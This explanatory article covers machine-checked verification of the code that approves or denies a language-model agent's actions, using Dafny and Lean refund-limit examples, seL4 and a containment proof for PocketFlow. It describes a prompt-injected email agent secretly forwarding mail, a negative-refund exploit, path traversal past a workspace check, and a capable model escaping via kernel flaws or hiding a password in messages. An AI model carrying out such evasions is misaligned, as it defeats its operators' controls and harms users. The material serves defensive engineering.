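# Machine-checked verification of decision logic in language-model agents, and what must still be trusted

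## Agents, contracts and trusted code

A language-model agent is a program that acts on a language model's proposals by reading files, running commands, sending email or changing database records. The model produces only text. Ordinary software turns the text into actions, and part of that software decides which actions go ahead. Formal verification, which means proving with mathematical logic that a program meets a written specification, has long been used on operating-system kernels and compilers, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to the code that makes this decision. The resulting guarantee holds however the model behaves, but it depends on other things being right.

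### One pass round the agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's own machine. The agent assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. In Bolin's example, the tool request is JSON (structured text with named fields) that names the tool `shell` and gives the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The agent runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

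For a proof it helps to cut the round more finely:

1. The model emits text.
2. A parser turns the text into a typed action, meaning a value of a fixed data type such as `DeleteFile(path)` or `SendEmail(recipient, body)`. Text that fits no action goes no further.
3. Decision logic, a piece of deterministic code, takes the agent's current state and the proposed action and returns a verdict: execute, deny, or escalate to a human.
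4. Effectful code, the code that reads or changes the world outside the program, carries out an approved action.
5. The result goes back into the prompt, and the model sees it on the next round.

Real agents often don't follow this structure exactly. For instance, Codex's sandbox covers only its built-in shell tool, and tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. A proof about step 3 protects only what passes through step 3, a condition that *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) calls effect exclusivity.

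Erik Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* (*ACM Queue*, 2025) motivates proof at this point in the loop with the example of an email assistant that has two harmless-looking tools, one to fetch mail and one to send it. The user asks for a summary of the inbox. One message tells the agent to forward the summary to an outside address and not mention it, and the agent does so. Logs reveal the leak only afterwards. Consent pop-ups teach people to click "Allow" without reading. A monitor that aborts the run midway still acts after the agent has read the private mail.

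Meijer proposes that the agent write out its whole plan as a structured workflow, together with a proof that the plan is safe, and that nothing run until a checker accepts the proof. He returned to the idea in a 2026 talk, *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls*. The drawback is that the model has to commit to a plan before it has seen any results. Meijer expects this to improve the model's reasoning, though he concedes that nobody has formally measured the effect. Moon and Varshney instead prove the software around the model correct once, before deployment, and that software then handles each action as it arrives.

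### Contracts

A contract pairs a precondition, which must hold before a function runs, with a postcondition, which must hold when it returns. The usual notation is the Hoare triple {P} f {Q}, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare. It means that if P is true when f starts, and f finishes, then Q is true at that point. The triple doesn't guarantee that f finishes, and many proof tools also require a proof that it does.

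Suppose an agent has a spending limit. Two lines of code enforce it:

```
{ spent ≤ limit }
if spent + cost ≤ limit then
    spent := spent + cost
{ spent ≤ limit }
```

If the test succeeds, the new total is `spent + cost`, which the test has just compared with the limit. If the test fails, nothing changes and the precondition already gives the answer. That is the whole proof, and it covers every value of the three numbers. (It covers a negative cost as well, which would lower the total. The contract as written has nothing against that.)

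A test suite would try some values, say a limit of 100 with 90 spent and a cost of 5, and leave the rest untested. Meijer repeats an old observation that testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain. A pen-and-paper proof does cover every case, provided that neither its author nor its readers skipped a step. In a machine-checked proof, a program has confirmed that each step follows by the rules of logic. Freer and Subramanian (2026) point out in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that side conditions a mathematician would accept without comment must be proved explicitly. They also mention a practical benefit described by the mathematician Terence Tao. When someone improves a constant in a theorem from 12 to 11, the tool identifies exactly which later steps need another look. Programmers edit decision logic far more often than mathematicians edit theorems, so this benefit may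 matter as much for decision logic as the initial certainty.

No automated check confirms that the contract is the one its author wanted. In Meijer's example, a user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the postcondition requires both files to be gone. The model's plan deletes `*.txt`, every text file in the directory. A verifier accepts the plan because it meets the postcondition. Meijer's remedy is to add a frame condition, a clause requiring every file outside the intended set to stay unchanged, which the wildcard plan fails. The name comes from the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969.

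### Why the model gets no useful contract

In this notation, f can be a neural network, but Q can then be hard to state. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that formal methods need a mathematical statement of correctness. Image classifiers have one in local robustness, which requires every input within a small distance of a correctly labelled picture to get the same label. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, name it as the most widely studied property. It is hard to see what formula could express "this command is what the user wanted" across all conversations.

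Even if someone found the formula, a verifier that treats the model as a black box would, in the worst case, have to query the model on every possible input, as Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), there are about 10^47 possible prompts of exactly ten tokens.

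Verifiers that analyze the network itself help, but they are far from handling current language models, which have billions of parameters. They compute bounds layer by layer, from the range of allowed inputs to a range of possible outputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the exact problem is NP-complete even for networks of ReLU units, a very simple and common type, so a verifier that always reaches an answer can need exponential time. Memory is also a limit, since a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units takes about 4 gigabytes before the verifier stores any bounds. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, puts the practical limit at roughly ten million parameters, beyond which verifiers time out or return bounds too loose to use.

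There has been limited progress. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports verifying one behaviour, closing quotation marks, at the scale of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The proof concerns a specially constructed artifact rather than the original model's own mechanism. Moon and Varshney also list tools that bound how often a model breaks a rule, given an assumed distribution of prompts. Such a bound is useful, but an attacker who writes the prompts need not follow that distribution.

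So the contract for the model can guarantee only that it returns some value of the action type. The code that makes the decision, by contrast, is conventional software, as Moon and Varshney stress, and often consists of comparisons, list lookups and case distinctions over a modest number of data types. A programmer can write down what this code should do and use existing tools to prove that it does so.

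### Proof assistants and automated verifiers

Those tools come in two main kinds. One is the proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, in which a user states a theorem and constructs its proof with help from search procedures. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof.

Freer and Subramanian give a toy example that is close to an agent's decision logic. A function takes a list of policy results, each either *allow* or *deny*. It returns *deny* if the list is empty or the first entry is *deny*. If the first entry is *allow*, it moves on to the rest of the list, so a list of nothing but *allow* also ends in *deny*. The theorem is that one *deny* anywhere in the list forces the answer *deny*. The proof is by induction on the entries before that *deny*. If there are none, the function returns *deny* at once. Otherwise the first entry is either *deny*, and the function returns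 *deny*, or *allow*, which leaves a shorter list for which the theorem already holds. The proof takes a handful of lines in Lean. The example also shows that a true theorem can guarantee very little, since a function that always returned *deny* would satisfy this one.

An automated verifier such as Dafny or Verus requires less proof writing. The programmer writes the contract next to the code, and the tool translates both into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether such formulas can be satisfied. For the spending limit, the solver searches for numbers where the old total is within the limit, the test succeeds, and the new total is over the limit. No such numbers exist, so the contract holds. When the solver does find values that violate a contract, they give the programmer a counterexample. If it stops without an answer, which happens fairly often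 in harder proofs, the programmer adds intermediate claims until the solver can complete the proof.

An automated verifier requires much less writing than a proof assistant, but its users rely on the solver and on the translation into formulas, while users of a proof assistant rely mainly on the kernel. Language models can now write proofs, which is changing the amount of labour involved. Moon and Varshney used a pipeline of language models to produce specifications and proofs in Dafny. If a reliable checker accepts a proof, it matters little whether the model that wrote it is unreliable, but such a model can still introduce serious errors into the specification.

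### The trusted base: seL4

The trusted computing base, or trusted base, is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish. The best-known precedent for stating one explicitly is seL4, a microkernel, which is a minimal operating-system core that isolates programs from one another. The paper *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof, machine-checked in Isabelle/HOL, that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C behave only as an abstract specification permits.

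The proof uses refinement to relate three layers. An abstract specification describes what each system call does, a more detailed, executable one describes how, and the C code implements it. For each adjacent pair, the team proved that every step of the lower layer corresponds to a step the upper layer allows. Under the proof's assumptions, it follows that the kernel never crashes and that every system call terminates. The team modelled user programs as free to do anything with the state they can reach, so the theorem holds for benign, buggy and malicious programs alike. Proofs about agents treat the language model in much the same way.

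The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel by Klein and colleagues assumed the correctness of the C compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the hardware, the management of caches and address translation, and about 1,200 lines of startup code. The specification must also be trusted. Klein and colleagues concede that such a proof only shows that the implementation has the same bugs as its specification, but reply that the specification is a third the size of the C code and easier to reason about.

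According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now checks the compiled machine code against the C code on some processor architectures, so the compiler and linker no longer have to be trusted there. The checking tools must be trusted instead, including the SMT solver Z3, which the project considers to provide less assurance than Isabelle.

The seL4 project reports no functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code: hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and start-up code. This is the project's own account, but the pattern is roughly what one would expect, since the proof assumes that these parts are correct. The original effort also allows a rough comparison with ordinary use. Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects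 before verification of the C code began in earnest, and verification exposed another 144, many of them typos or misreadings of the specification. The project did not set out to compare proof with testing, and a serious test campaign would surely have caught some of the 144.

All this was expensive. The proof took about 20 person-years, including research and tool building, against 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel.

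The trusted base for an agent is different. Moon and Varshney list the safety policy, the relations that tie the abstract model to the concrete one, the claim that real effects match the modelled ones, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and a small piece of code that hands over the language model's action, but not the language model itself.

### A pure core with effects around it

Much of the effort to verify seL4 came from state that many parts of the kernel share. Klein and colleagues explain that a claim about a shared data structure needs a proof for every kernel operation that might disturb it, and around 80% of the properties they proved concern the preservation of such claims. One late feature changed less than 5% of the code, but re-verification took about 17% of the original proof effort.

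A pure function avoids this. Increment's *A primer on functional architecture* defines a pure function as one that always returns the same output for the same input and has no side effects. Its contract mentions only its arguments and result, and it needs no frame condition because it changes nothing else. By contrast, proving a theorem about `delete_file` requires a mathematical model of the file system, and anyone relying on the proof has to trust that model.

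Programmers had reasons to favor this separation well before agents existed, mainly that it makes code easier to test and read. Gary Bernhardt's Destroy All Software screencast *Functional Core, Imperative Shell* shows a Twitter client whose pure core manages tweets, merges timelines and renders text. An imperative shell around it handles the keyboard, screen, database and network, and acts on the values the core returns. In a related talk, *Boundaries*, he argues for using simple values as the interface between components. The seL4 team similarly wrote their kernel first in Haskell, a language that makes side effects explicit, and then rewrote it by hand in C. They verified the C code even though it is full of side effects, so purity makes verification easier but is not required for it.

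In an agent, the shell reads whatever the decision depends on, such as the money spent so far or the directories the user has opened to the agent, and packs it into one value. It passes that value and the proposed action to the decision function, which returns a verdict. The function doesn't access the disk or the network, so it is a good candidate for the verified core, the part of the program whose contracts a machine has proved. The shell must still read the state correctly and follow the verdict, and the proof of the core doesn't show that it does.

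## Writing a contract for a decision function

Suppose a shop runs an agent that answers complaints and can propose refunds. It may refund at most 10,000 cents at a time and 50,000 cents a day, and it has refunded 43,000 cents so far today. The shell packs these three numbers into a state and passes the state and the model's proposed amount to the function `decide`, which returns execute, deny or escalate.

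### The contract and its proof

In Dafny, the types and the function might look like this:

```
datatype State = State(spent: int, cap: int, limit: int)
datatype Verdict = Execute | Deny | Escalate

function decide(s: State, amount: int): (v: Verdict)
  requires 0 < amount
  ensures v == Execute ==>
    0 < amount <= s.cap && s.spent + amount <= s.limit
{
  if amount > s.cap then Deny
  else if s.spent + amount > s.limit then Escalate
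  else Execute
}
```

A `State` is a record of three whole numbers, and a `Verdict` is one of three values. The `requires` line is the precondition. The `ensures` lines are the postcondition, in which `v` stands for the result, `==>` for "implies" and `&&` for "and". The body, in braces, refuses any refund over the cap and sends any refund that would exceed the daily limit to a human. The shop decides which verdict each case gets, and the contract would still hold if the two were swapped.

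In ordinary logical notation, the claim is that for every state and every amount greater than zero:

decide(state, amount) = Execute ⇒ (0 < amount ≤ cap) ∧ (spent + amount ≤ limit)

The proof follows the branches of the body:

- If amount > cap, the function returns Deny, so the left side of the implication is false. As Dafny's introductory guide points out, an implication with a false left side is true, and nothing remains to prove.
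- If amount ≤ cap but spent + amount > limit, the function returns Escalate, and the implication is again true because its left side is false.
- Otherwise the function returns Execute, and every part of the right side needs a reason. The first test failed, so amount ≤ cap. The second test failed, so spent + amount ≤ limit. The precondition supplies 0 < amount.

With today's numbers, a proposed refund of 6,000 is under the cap and would bring the total to 49,000, so `decide` returns Execute. A refund of 8,000 is also under the cap, but it would bring the total to 51,000, which is over the limit of 50,000, so `decide` returns Escalate. A refund of 7,000 would bring the total to exactly 50,000, which is allowed, so `decide` returns Execute.

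Dafny should find this proof without help, because the body is a short chain of comparisons. Loops need more work. *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2024) includes a method that finds the smallest number in an array. Its five-line body needs six lines of annotation, three of which are loop invariants, conditions that hold before and after every pass through the loop. Decision logic can often avoid loops, for example by testing membership in a set instead of searching a list.

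The author can also ask Dafny to check particular values, with a line such as `assert decide(State(43000, 10000, 50000), 6000) == Execute`. Dafny can prove this assertion before the program runs because `decide` is a `function`, whose body Dafny can expand inside a proof. If `decide` were a `method`, Dafny's word for ordinary imperative code, the proof of a caller could use only its contract. The assertion would then fail, because the contract doesn't guarantee `Execute` for any input, and even a method that denied everything would satisfy it. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) counts the hidden method body as an advantage because it keeps verification modular, so a programmer can rewrite the body without disturbing the proofs of its callers.

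### When the amount comes from a model

The caller must make a precondition true before the call, and the function body may then rely on it. If the caller is also written in Dafny, the verifier rejects any call for which it cannot prove that the amount is positive.

A language model supplies an amount without proving that it is positive. Telling the model in its prompt to propose only positive amounts may make others rare, but the contract requires every amount to be positive. The code between the model and `decide` must therefore ensure this, but in this example that code is an unverified shell, where nothing enforces the requirement. According to Dafny's reference manual, the compiler omits specifications from the executable code, so the running program contains the two `if` tests but not `requires 0 < amount`.

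Now suppose the model proposes a refund of −3,000, by mistake or because a customer told it to in a message. That is not above the cap, and 43,000 − 3,000 = 40,000 is not above the limit, so `decide` returns Execute and the shell lowers the recorded spending to 40,000. The agent can then refund 10,000 more today, when it should have had 7,000 left. If the payment provider ignores negative refunds, the shop has received no money back, and one more refund of 10,000 brings the recorded total to 50,000 while customers have received 53,000. The proof is still correct, because it covered only positive amounts.

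If the precondition is deleted from the source code, Dafny rejects the function, because the body returns Execute for −3,000 while the postcondition requires a positive amount. But a programmer could silence the error by also deleting `0 <` from the postcondition. Dafny would then verify a function that returns Execute for −3,000.

### A total function or a check before the call

One remedy is to make the function total, meaning that it accepts every value of its argument types and has no precondition:

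```
function decide(s: State, amount: int): (v: Verdict)
  ensures v == Execute ==>
    0 < amount <= s.cap && s.spent + amount <= s.limit
{
  if amount <= 0 || amount > s.cap then Deny
  else if s.spent + amount > s.limit then Escalate
  else Execute
}
```

The symbol `||` means "or". The proof has the same three cases as before, except that 0 < amount now follows from a failed test in the body, which the compiler keeps. The proposal of −3,000 gets a Deny. The function's Dafny type also changes from `(State, int) --> Verdict`, for functions that may have preconditions, to `(State, int) -> Verdict`, for total functions.

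The alternative is to keep the precondition and put a runtime check in front of the call. *Calling verified code from unverified code*, from the developers of Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, advises against any precondition on a function that unverified code can call. Where the precondition matters, it suggests a wrapper and gives array lookup as an example. The inner function requires the index to lie within the array. The wrapper tests the index, calls the inner function if the test succeeds, and otherwise returns `None`, Rust's value for a missing result. Verus proves that the test ensures the precondition. The programmer also marks the inner function `unsafe`, so a caller who skips the test has to declare that in the code.

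For refunds, the wrapper would be a single line, `if 0 < amount then decide(s, amount) else Deny`, which is itself a total function. If a tool also verifies the wrapper, the two remedies differ in little more than where the test appears.

They differ a good deal when the test is in the unverified shell. Someone may later add a second route to `decide`, such as a nightly job that processes a backlog of complaints, and forget the test there, and no tool would report the omission. However, a check in the shell can return a message explaining what was wrong with the model's proposal, whereas a bare `Deny` doesn't distinguish a nonsensical amount from an excessive one. (A fourth verdict, `Invalid`, would solve that inside the verified code.) For a function that runs as quickly as `decide`, the total version seems the better default. A wrapper makes more sense when the inner function has no sensible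 result to return for bad input, as with an array index, or when verified callers have already established the precondition and testing it again would be redundant.

A narrower type can exclude some invalid amounts. Dafny's quick reference lists `nat`, the type of non-negative integers, and *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), an agent runtime written in Lean, uses the equivalent Lean type for an agent's budget limit and spending. With such a type, −3,000 is not a legal amount, so the parser must reject it. Zero is still allowed, and number types can change meaning when a tool translates the code into another language.

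### From one decision to a whole run

The postcondition covers a single call, but the shop wants its limit to hold all day, over perhaps hundreds of proposals. The claim for a whole run is an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Here it is spent ≤ limit. To state it, the author defines a step, which applies one verdict to the state, and a run, which takes a list of proposals one at a time:

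```
function step(s: State, amount: int): State
{
  if decide(s, amount) == Execute
  then s.(spent := s.spent + amount)
  else s
}

function run(s: State, proposals: seq<int>): State
  decreases |proposals|
{
  if |proposals| == 0 then s
  else run(step(s, proposals[0]), proposals[1..])
}

lemma StaysWithinLimit(s: State, proposals: seq<int>)
  requires s.spent <= s.limit
  ensures run(s, proposals).spent <= run(s, proposals).limit
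  decreases |proposals|
{
  if |proposals| > 0 {
    StaysWithinLimit(step(s, proposals[0]), proposals[1..]);
  }
}
```

The expression `s.(spent := ...)` makes a copy of the state with a new value for `spent`. The `decreases` lines give a quantity that shrinks with each recursive call, here the length of the list, so the recursion must end. A `lemma` is a theorem that Dafny checks but doesn't compile.

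The proof is by induction on the number of steps. At the start, spent is 43,000 and the limit is 50,000, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds after k steps, and the model makes another proposal. If the verdict is Execute, the new total is spent + amount, and the postcondition of `decide` guarantees that this is at most the limit. If the verdict is Deny or Escalate, the state doesn't change, so the invariant still holds. The Dafny lemma works through the same argument from the front of the list, handling the first step and then calling itself on the rest.

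The lemma holds for every list of integers, so it applies whatever the model proposes and in whatever order. For example, the proposals 6,000, 8,000, −3,000 and 1,000 lead to Execute, Escalate, Deny and Execute, and the day ends at exactly 50,000.

In their proof about PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, Moon and Varshney use the same two-part argument, with one lemma for the initial state and one for a step. Their final theorem is that in every state of a recorded run, each path the agent has read lies under its workspace directory, each tool it has called is on an allowlist, and the number of steps does not exceed a maximum.

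An induction has to cover every operation that changes the state, and it is easy to leave one out. Suppose a human approves the escalated refund of 8,000 and the shell adds it to `spent`. The total is now 51,000 and the invariant is false, although `decide` worked correctly. The shop could record approved exceptions in a separate field, or have the human raise the limit first, but either operation needs its own case in the proof, as does the reset at midnight. L3M has a similar, acknowledged gap. Its agents can lend part of their budget to agents they create, and a theorem shows that, for one batch of loans, the children's limits plus whatever the parent has left add up to no more than the parent's limit. Eisenach and colleagues write that extending the theorem to a whole run would need an invariant that also covers later loans, returns and updates.

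The definition of `run` also assumes that the shell passes each step the state that the previous step produced, and that refunds happen one at a time, since two simultaneous refunds can exceed the limit. Verus's developers suggest giving the state a type with private fields, so that unverified code can store a state and pass it back but cannot construct one with `spent` reset to zero.

Even a complete induction may prove less than the shop wants. The invariant spent ≤ limit would not have exposed the negative refund, because lowering the total keeps it under the limit. With the faulty version of `decide`, a model could propose −43,000, clear the counter, spend the day's allowance again and repeat this indefinitely, with the invariant true at every step. The shop needs a second theorem, that recorded spending never falls:

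step(state, amount).spent ≥ state.spent

This follows from `0 < amount` in the postcondition. It isn't an invariant in the earlier sense, because it compares two states. Moon and Varshney allow for this by writing a policy as a condition on the state before a step, the proposed action, the resulting event and the state afterwards. A condition on single states is then a special case.

### The same contract in Lean

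An ordinary Lean definition carries no `requires` or `ensures` clause. The author defines the function, and then states and proves a theorem about it:

```
structure State where
  spent : Int
  cap : Int
  limit : Int

inductive Verdict where
  | execute | deny | escalate

def decideRefund (s : State) (amount : Int) : Verdict :=
  if amount ≤ 0 ∨ amount > s.cap then .deny
  else if s.spent + amount > s.limit then .escalate
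  else .execute

theorem execute_within_limits (s : State) (amount : Int)
    (h : decideRefund s amount = .execute) :
    0 < amount ∧ amount ≤ s.cap ∧ s.spent + amount ≤ s.limit := by
  unfold decideRefund at h
  repeat' split at h
  all_goals first | contradiction | omega
```

The function has a longer name here because Lean already has a `decide`. The left side of the Dafny implication has become the assumption `h`, that the verdict was execute, and the right side is the conclusion after the colon. The three lines after `by` are the proof. They replace the function with its definition, split it into its branches, and prove each branch. In the deny and escalate branches, `h` equates two different verdicts, which is a contradiction. In the execute branch, `omega`, a procedure for integer arithmetic, derives the three inequalities from the failed tests.

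So the author has to guide the proof, whereas in Dafny the contract alone was enough. This takes little extra work for a function this small. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) notes that the automation in tools like Dafny also limits what they can express, while Lean allows a wider range of mathematical reasoning.

The theorem is also separate from the function, so an author can later add another theorem, such as one stating that spending never falls, without changing `decideRefund`. However, someone reading only the function won't see which theorems exist. In both languages, a change that breaks the contract shows up at build time. Eisenach and colleagues give this as a reason for writing a runtime in Lean.

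A precondition in Lean would be another assumption of the theorem, such as `(hpos : 0 < amount)`. The function would still accept −3,000, but the theorem would not apply to that call. The author can instead make the proof of 0 < amount an argument of the function, which forces every caller written in Lean to supply one. But Lean erases proofs when it compiles, so an unverified caller can still pass −3,000, just as it could in Dafny.

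### What a contract can express

A real refund agent needs more rules than these two limits. If the proposed action also names an order and an account, and the state records a little more, each rule becomes another condition after `v == Execute ==>`:

| Kind of rule | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Stay within the daily total | `s.spent + amount <= s.limit` |
| Allowlist | Pay only accounts on file | `account in s.accounts` |
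| Ordering | Look up the order before refunding it | `order in s.lookedUp` |
| Permission | Only a supervisor's session may refund more than 5,000 | `amount <= 5000 \|\| s.role == Supervisor` |

All four conditions depend only on the proposed action and the state. This includes the ordering rule, because the state records earlier lookups as a set, and the rule can be checked against the set's current value. Moon and Varshney call such properties boundary-enforceable. They exclude truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation, because judging those requires interpreting the model's words.

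The design of the action type also matters. A condition on `amount` is easy to write because `amount` is a number. If the agent's only action were to run a shell command, the same limit would have to be a condition on arbitrary program text, which hardly anyone could write correctly. Moon and Varshney therefore argue that a narrow interface gives a strong guarantee, while one with a general-purpose shell command gives very little.

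Promises that something will happen don't belong in the contract either. "Every valid refund eventually reaches the customer" depends on the shell, the payment provider and whether the model proposes the refund at all, none of which `decide` controls.

Whether the customer deserves the refund is harder still. An author could add a field `deserved` to the state and require `s.deserved` for every Execute, and Dafny would easily prove that the requirement holds. But if the language model sets the field, the theorem shows only that the agent never pays a refund unless the model has marked it as deserved. Eisenach and colleagues accept the same restriction for L3M, whose theorems limit what a tool call can do but don't establish whether the model should have made it.

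The shop can come closer by using facts it already records. It might require that the courier delivered the order within the past 30 days, that the refund is no larger than the price paid, and that the shop hasn't refunded the order before. A contract can include each of these conditions, provided the records are right. Together they would stop many undeserved refunds, but not a refund to a customer who falsely claims that a 6,000-cent vase arrived broken.

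## How a proof treats the model's output

The lemma about the refund agent treated the model's proposals as a finished list. A running agent calls the model again on every round of its loop, so it has no such list. A verifier can't usefully look inside the model, so the proof needs a rule about what each call may return.

In Dafny, the call could be a method without a body:

```
method {:extern} ProposeRefund(s: State) returns (amount: int)
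```

In Dafny, the marker `{:extern}` means that code written elsewhere supplies the result. The declaration has no postcondition, so a proof about the caller has to work for every integer that code might return (the arbitrary-output assumption).

The programmer can also leave that declaration alone and test the amount before any other code uses it:

```
method CheckedRefund(s: State) returns (amount: int)
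  requires 0 < s.cap
  ensures 0 < amount <= s.cap
{
  amount := ProposeRefund(s);
  if amount <= 0 || amount > s.cap {
    amount := 1;
  }
}
```

Callers of `CheckedRefund` can rely on a positive amount within the cap, because the amount either passed the test or is the substitute, one cent. (A refund of one cent would annoy the customer, but it meets the contract.)

The programmer can instead add `ensures 0 < amount <= s.cap` to `ProposeRefund`. Dafny has no body to check this line against, so it accepts the line as an axiom, a statement assumed without proof. Callers can then rely on the bound in their proofs, as they can with `CheckedRefund`, but the running program doesn't enforce it, so if the model proposes −3,000, the program uses that amount.

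| Treatment of the model call | What the rest of the proof can use | What it adds to the trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| Any output is possible | Only the type of the output | The code that turns the model's text into a value of that type |
| Output checked before use | The contract | The same code, plus any unverified functions that the check calls |
| Postcondition assumed | The postcondition | The model's behaviour at that call |

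Researchers have built systems on all three.

### Any output is possible

Moon and Varshney's containment verification method relies on the arbitrary-output assumption. Their Dafny code represents the model as a method called `GetActionFromLLM`, which takes the agent's configuration and current state and returns an `Action`. Its precondition requires the state to be well formed, and it has no postcondition and no body. They call this havoc oracle semantics, where the oracle is the model and "havoc" is the verification term for giving a variable an arbitrary value.

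Their theorem is about labelled transition systems. Such a system consists of a set of states, a set A of actions, a set of events, a start state, and a relation that says which steps are possible. A step

s —(a / e)→ s′

means that in state s, after the model issues action a, the system may emit event e and move to state s′. An event stands for something that reaches the outside world, such as a payment. In the refund example, with 43,000 cents spent, the action "refund 6,000" leads to the event "pay 6,000" and a state with 49,000 spent. The action "refund −3,000" leads to an event with no effect, and the state stays as it was. Every action must have at least one possible step in every state, so the system always has a response, if only a refusal.

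The safety policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on a whole step. For refunds, it could require every payment event to have a positive amount within both the cap and what remains of the daily limit. Because the policy covers the event, it restricts what the software emits as well as what it writes in its own records.

Moon and Varshney let the model be any function from the history so far to an action. Its choices may depend on the whole history, and it may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a customer's message. If the model picks at random, they fix one outcome of the random draws and apply the argument to each outcome separately. Every such function produces a run that uses some sequence of actions from A, and the proof covers all such sequences.

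The proof compares two transition systems with the same actions. One is an abstract model that is simple enough to read and reason about, and the other describes the implementation. Suppose the refund software keeps a list of every payment with its time and order number, while the abstract model keeps only a running total. A state relation pairs the states that correspond, here those where the total equals the sum of the list. An event relation pairs a detailed payment record with the bare amount. The implementation refines the abstract model if three conditions hold:

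- R1, initial states: the state relation pairs the two start states.
- R2, step simulation: for any paired states, and any step the implementation can take from there with action a, the abstract model has a step with the same action that emits a paired event and ends in a paired state.
- R3, safety preservation: whenever two steps match in this way and the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the implementation's step satisfies the implementation's policy.

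If the list contains payments of 20,000 and 23,000, the total is 43,000. A refund of 6,000 adds an entry to the list and 6,000 to the total, so the sum of the list and the total are both 49,000 and the states still correspond. A bug that paid the customer without adding to the list would violate R2, because the abstract model has no step that pays 6,000 and leaves the total unchanged.

The soundness theorem has two premises. The abstract model must satisfy its policy at every step for every sequence of actions, and the implementation must refine the abstract model. The conclusion is that the implementation satisfies its own policy at every step, whatever model chooses the actions. The proof is by induction:

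1. Fix any model and any run that it can produce, with actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on.
2. By R1, the start states correspond.
3. Suppose the states correspond after i steps, and the implementation takes its next step with action aᵢ. By R2, the abstract model has a matching step with aᵢ, after which the states correspond again.
4. Repeating this gives an abstract run with exactly the same actions. The first premise covers every sequence of actions, so the abstract policy holds at each step of this run.
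5. By R3, the implementation's policy holds at each step of the original run.

The argument uses only one fact about the model, that each aᵢ belongs to A.

This general argument is short, and most of the work is in establishing its two premises for a real piece of software. To prove R2, Moon and Varshney needed an invariant stronger than the policy itself. Their invariant requires, for example, that the recorded history be as long as the step counter implies. The conclusion is about modelled events, and a corollary extends it to real effects by assuming effect exclusivity.

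### PocketFlow and its trusted base

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework that its developer advertises as 100 lines long. An agent in PocketFlow is a graph. Each node does some work and then emits an action, and the framework follows the edge labeled with that action to the next node. The proof covers this dispatch loop for an interface with four kinds of action.

The policy permits a read event only for a path under the workspace directory, a tool-call event only for a tool on the allowlist, and a step event only while the agent is under its step limit. Only permitted events enter the record, so every recorded run satisfies the three invariants on paths, tools and step count.

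The pipeline of language models wrote specifications and proofs for two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents before it answers. In four runs, Dafny accepted every final proof, including one in which the rule about tools held only because the record of tool calls was always empty. Dafny checked each path through the graph separately, in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, and each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. This is very little effort compared with verifying the seL4 kernel, but a dispatch loop with four kinds of action is also far smaller than a kernel.

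Dafny then compiled the verified code to Python. A test suite fed the Python program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and the program recorded only permitted events. The published trusted base of this deployed system has five entries:

- The concrete policy. Its rule for file reads requires the path to start with the workspace directory. Unless other code resolves paths first, `/workspace/../keys.txt` satisfies the rule, although the file lies outside the workspace.
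- The state and event relations. This entry looks more cautious than necessary, since the theorem's conclusion mentions only the concrete policy, and Dafny checks R1 to R3 for whatever relations the author picks.
- Effect exclusivity, which the runtime around the verified loop has to provide.
- The type boundary, which consists of the parser for the model's raw text, the function that supplies actions, and a small shim that connects this function to the compiled code. The proof covers every value of type `Action`, but Python doesn't enforce that type by itself, so these pieces must never hand over anything else.
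- Dafny's verifier and compiler.

The list doesn't include the model, its prompt or its training. The transition system also leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware faults, so the theorem wouldn't cover two refunds that run at the same moment.

### Does the guarantee depend on the model's capability?

Moon and Varshney claim that the proof still holds when the model becomes more capable, and they are right about the theorem itself. A model that plans better picks a different sequence of actions, and the proof already covers that sequence. But evidence from testing or training a model concerns that model's behaviour and may not carry over to a more capable one.

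The proof assumes that the running software matches its specification. Moon and Varshney are right that this match does not weaken as models improve, since it is a property of deterministic code, but a more capable model is more likely to find any gap that already exists. They mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let a program gain full control of the machine and went undiscovered for nearly a decade, until 2026. During those years, a proof about an agent on an affected machine would have been equally valid, but the agent's confinement would have depended on nobody finding the flaw, including the agent. They therefore recommend a sandbox underneath the verified layer.

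A more capable model can also do more harm with permitted actions. The set of permitted runs is the same for every model, but a better planner will find more harmful ones. The refund agent could spend its 50,000 cents a day on invented complaints from accomplices, with every payment positive, under the cap and within the limit. An agent that may read files and send messages could hide a password in a harmless-looking message.

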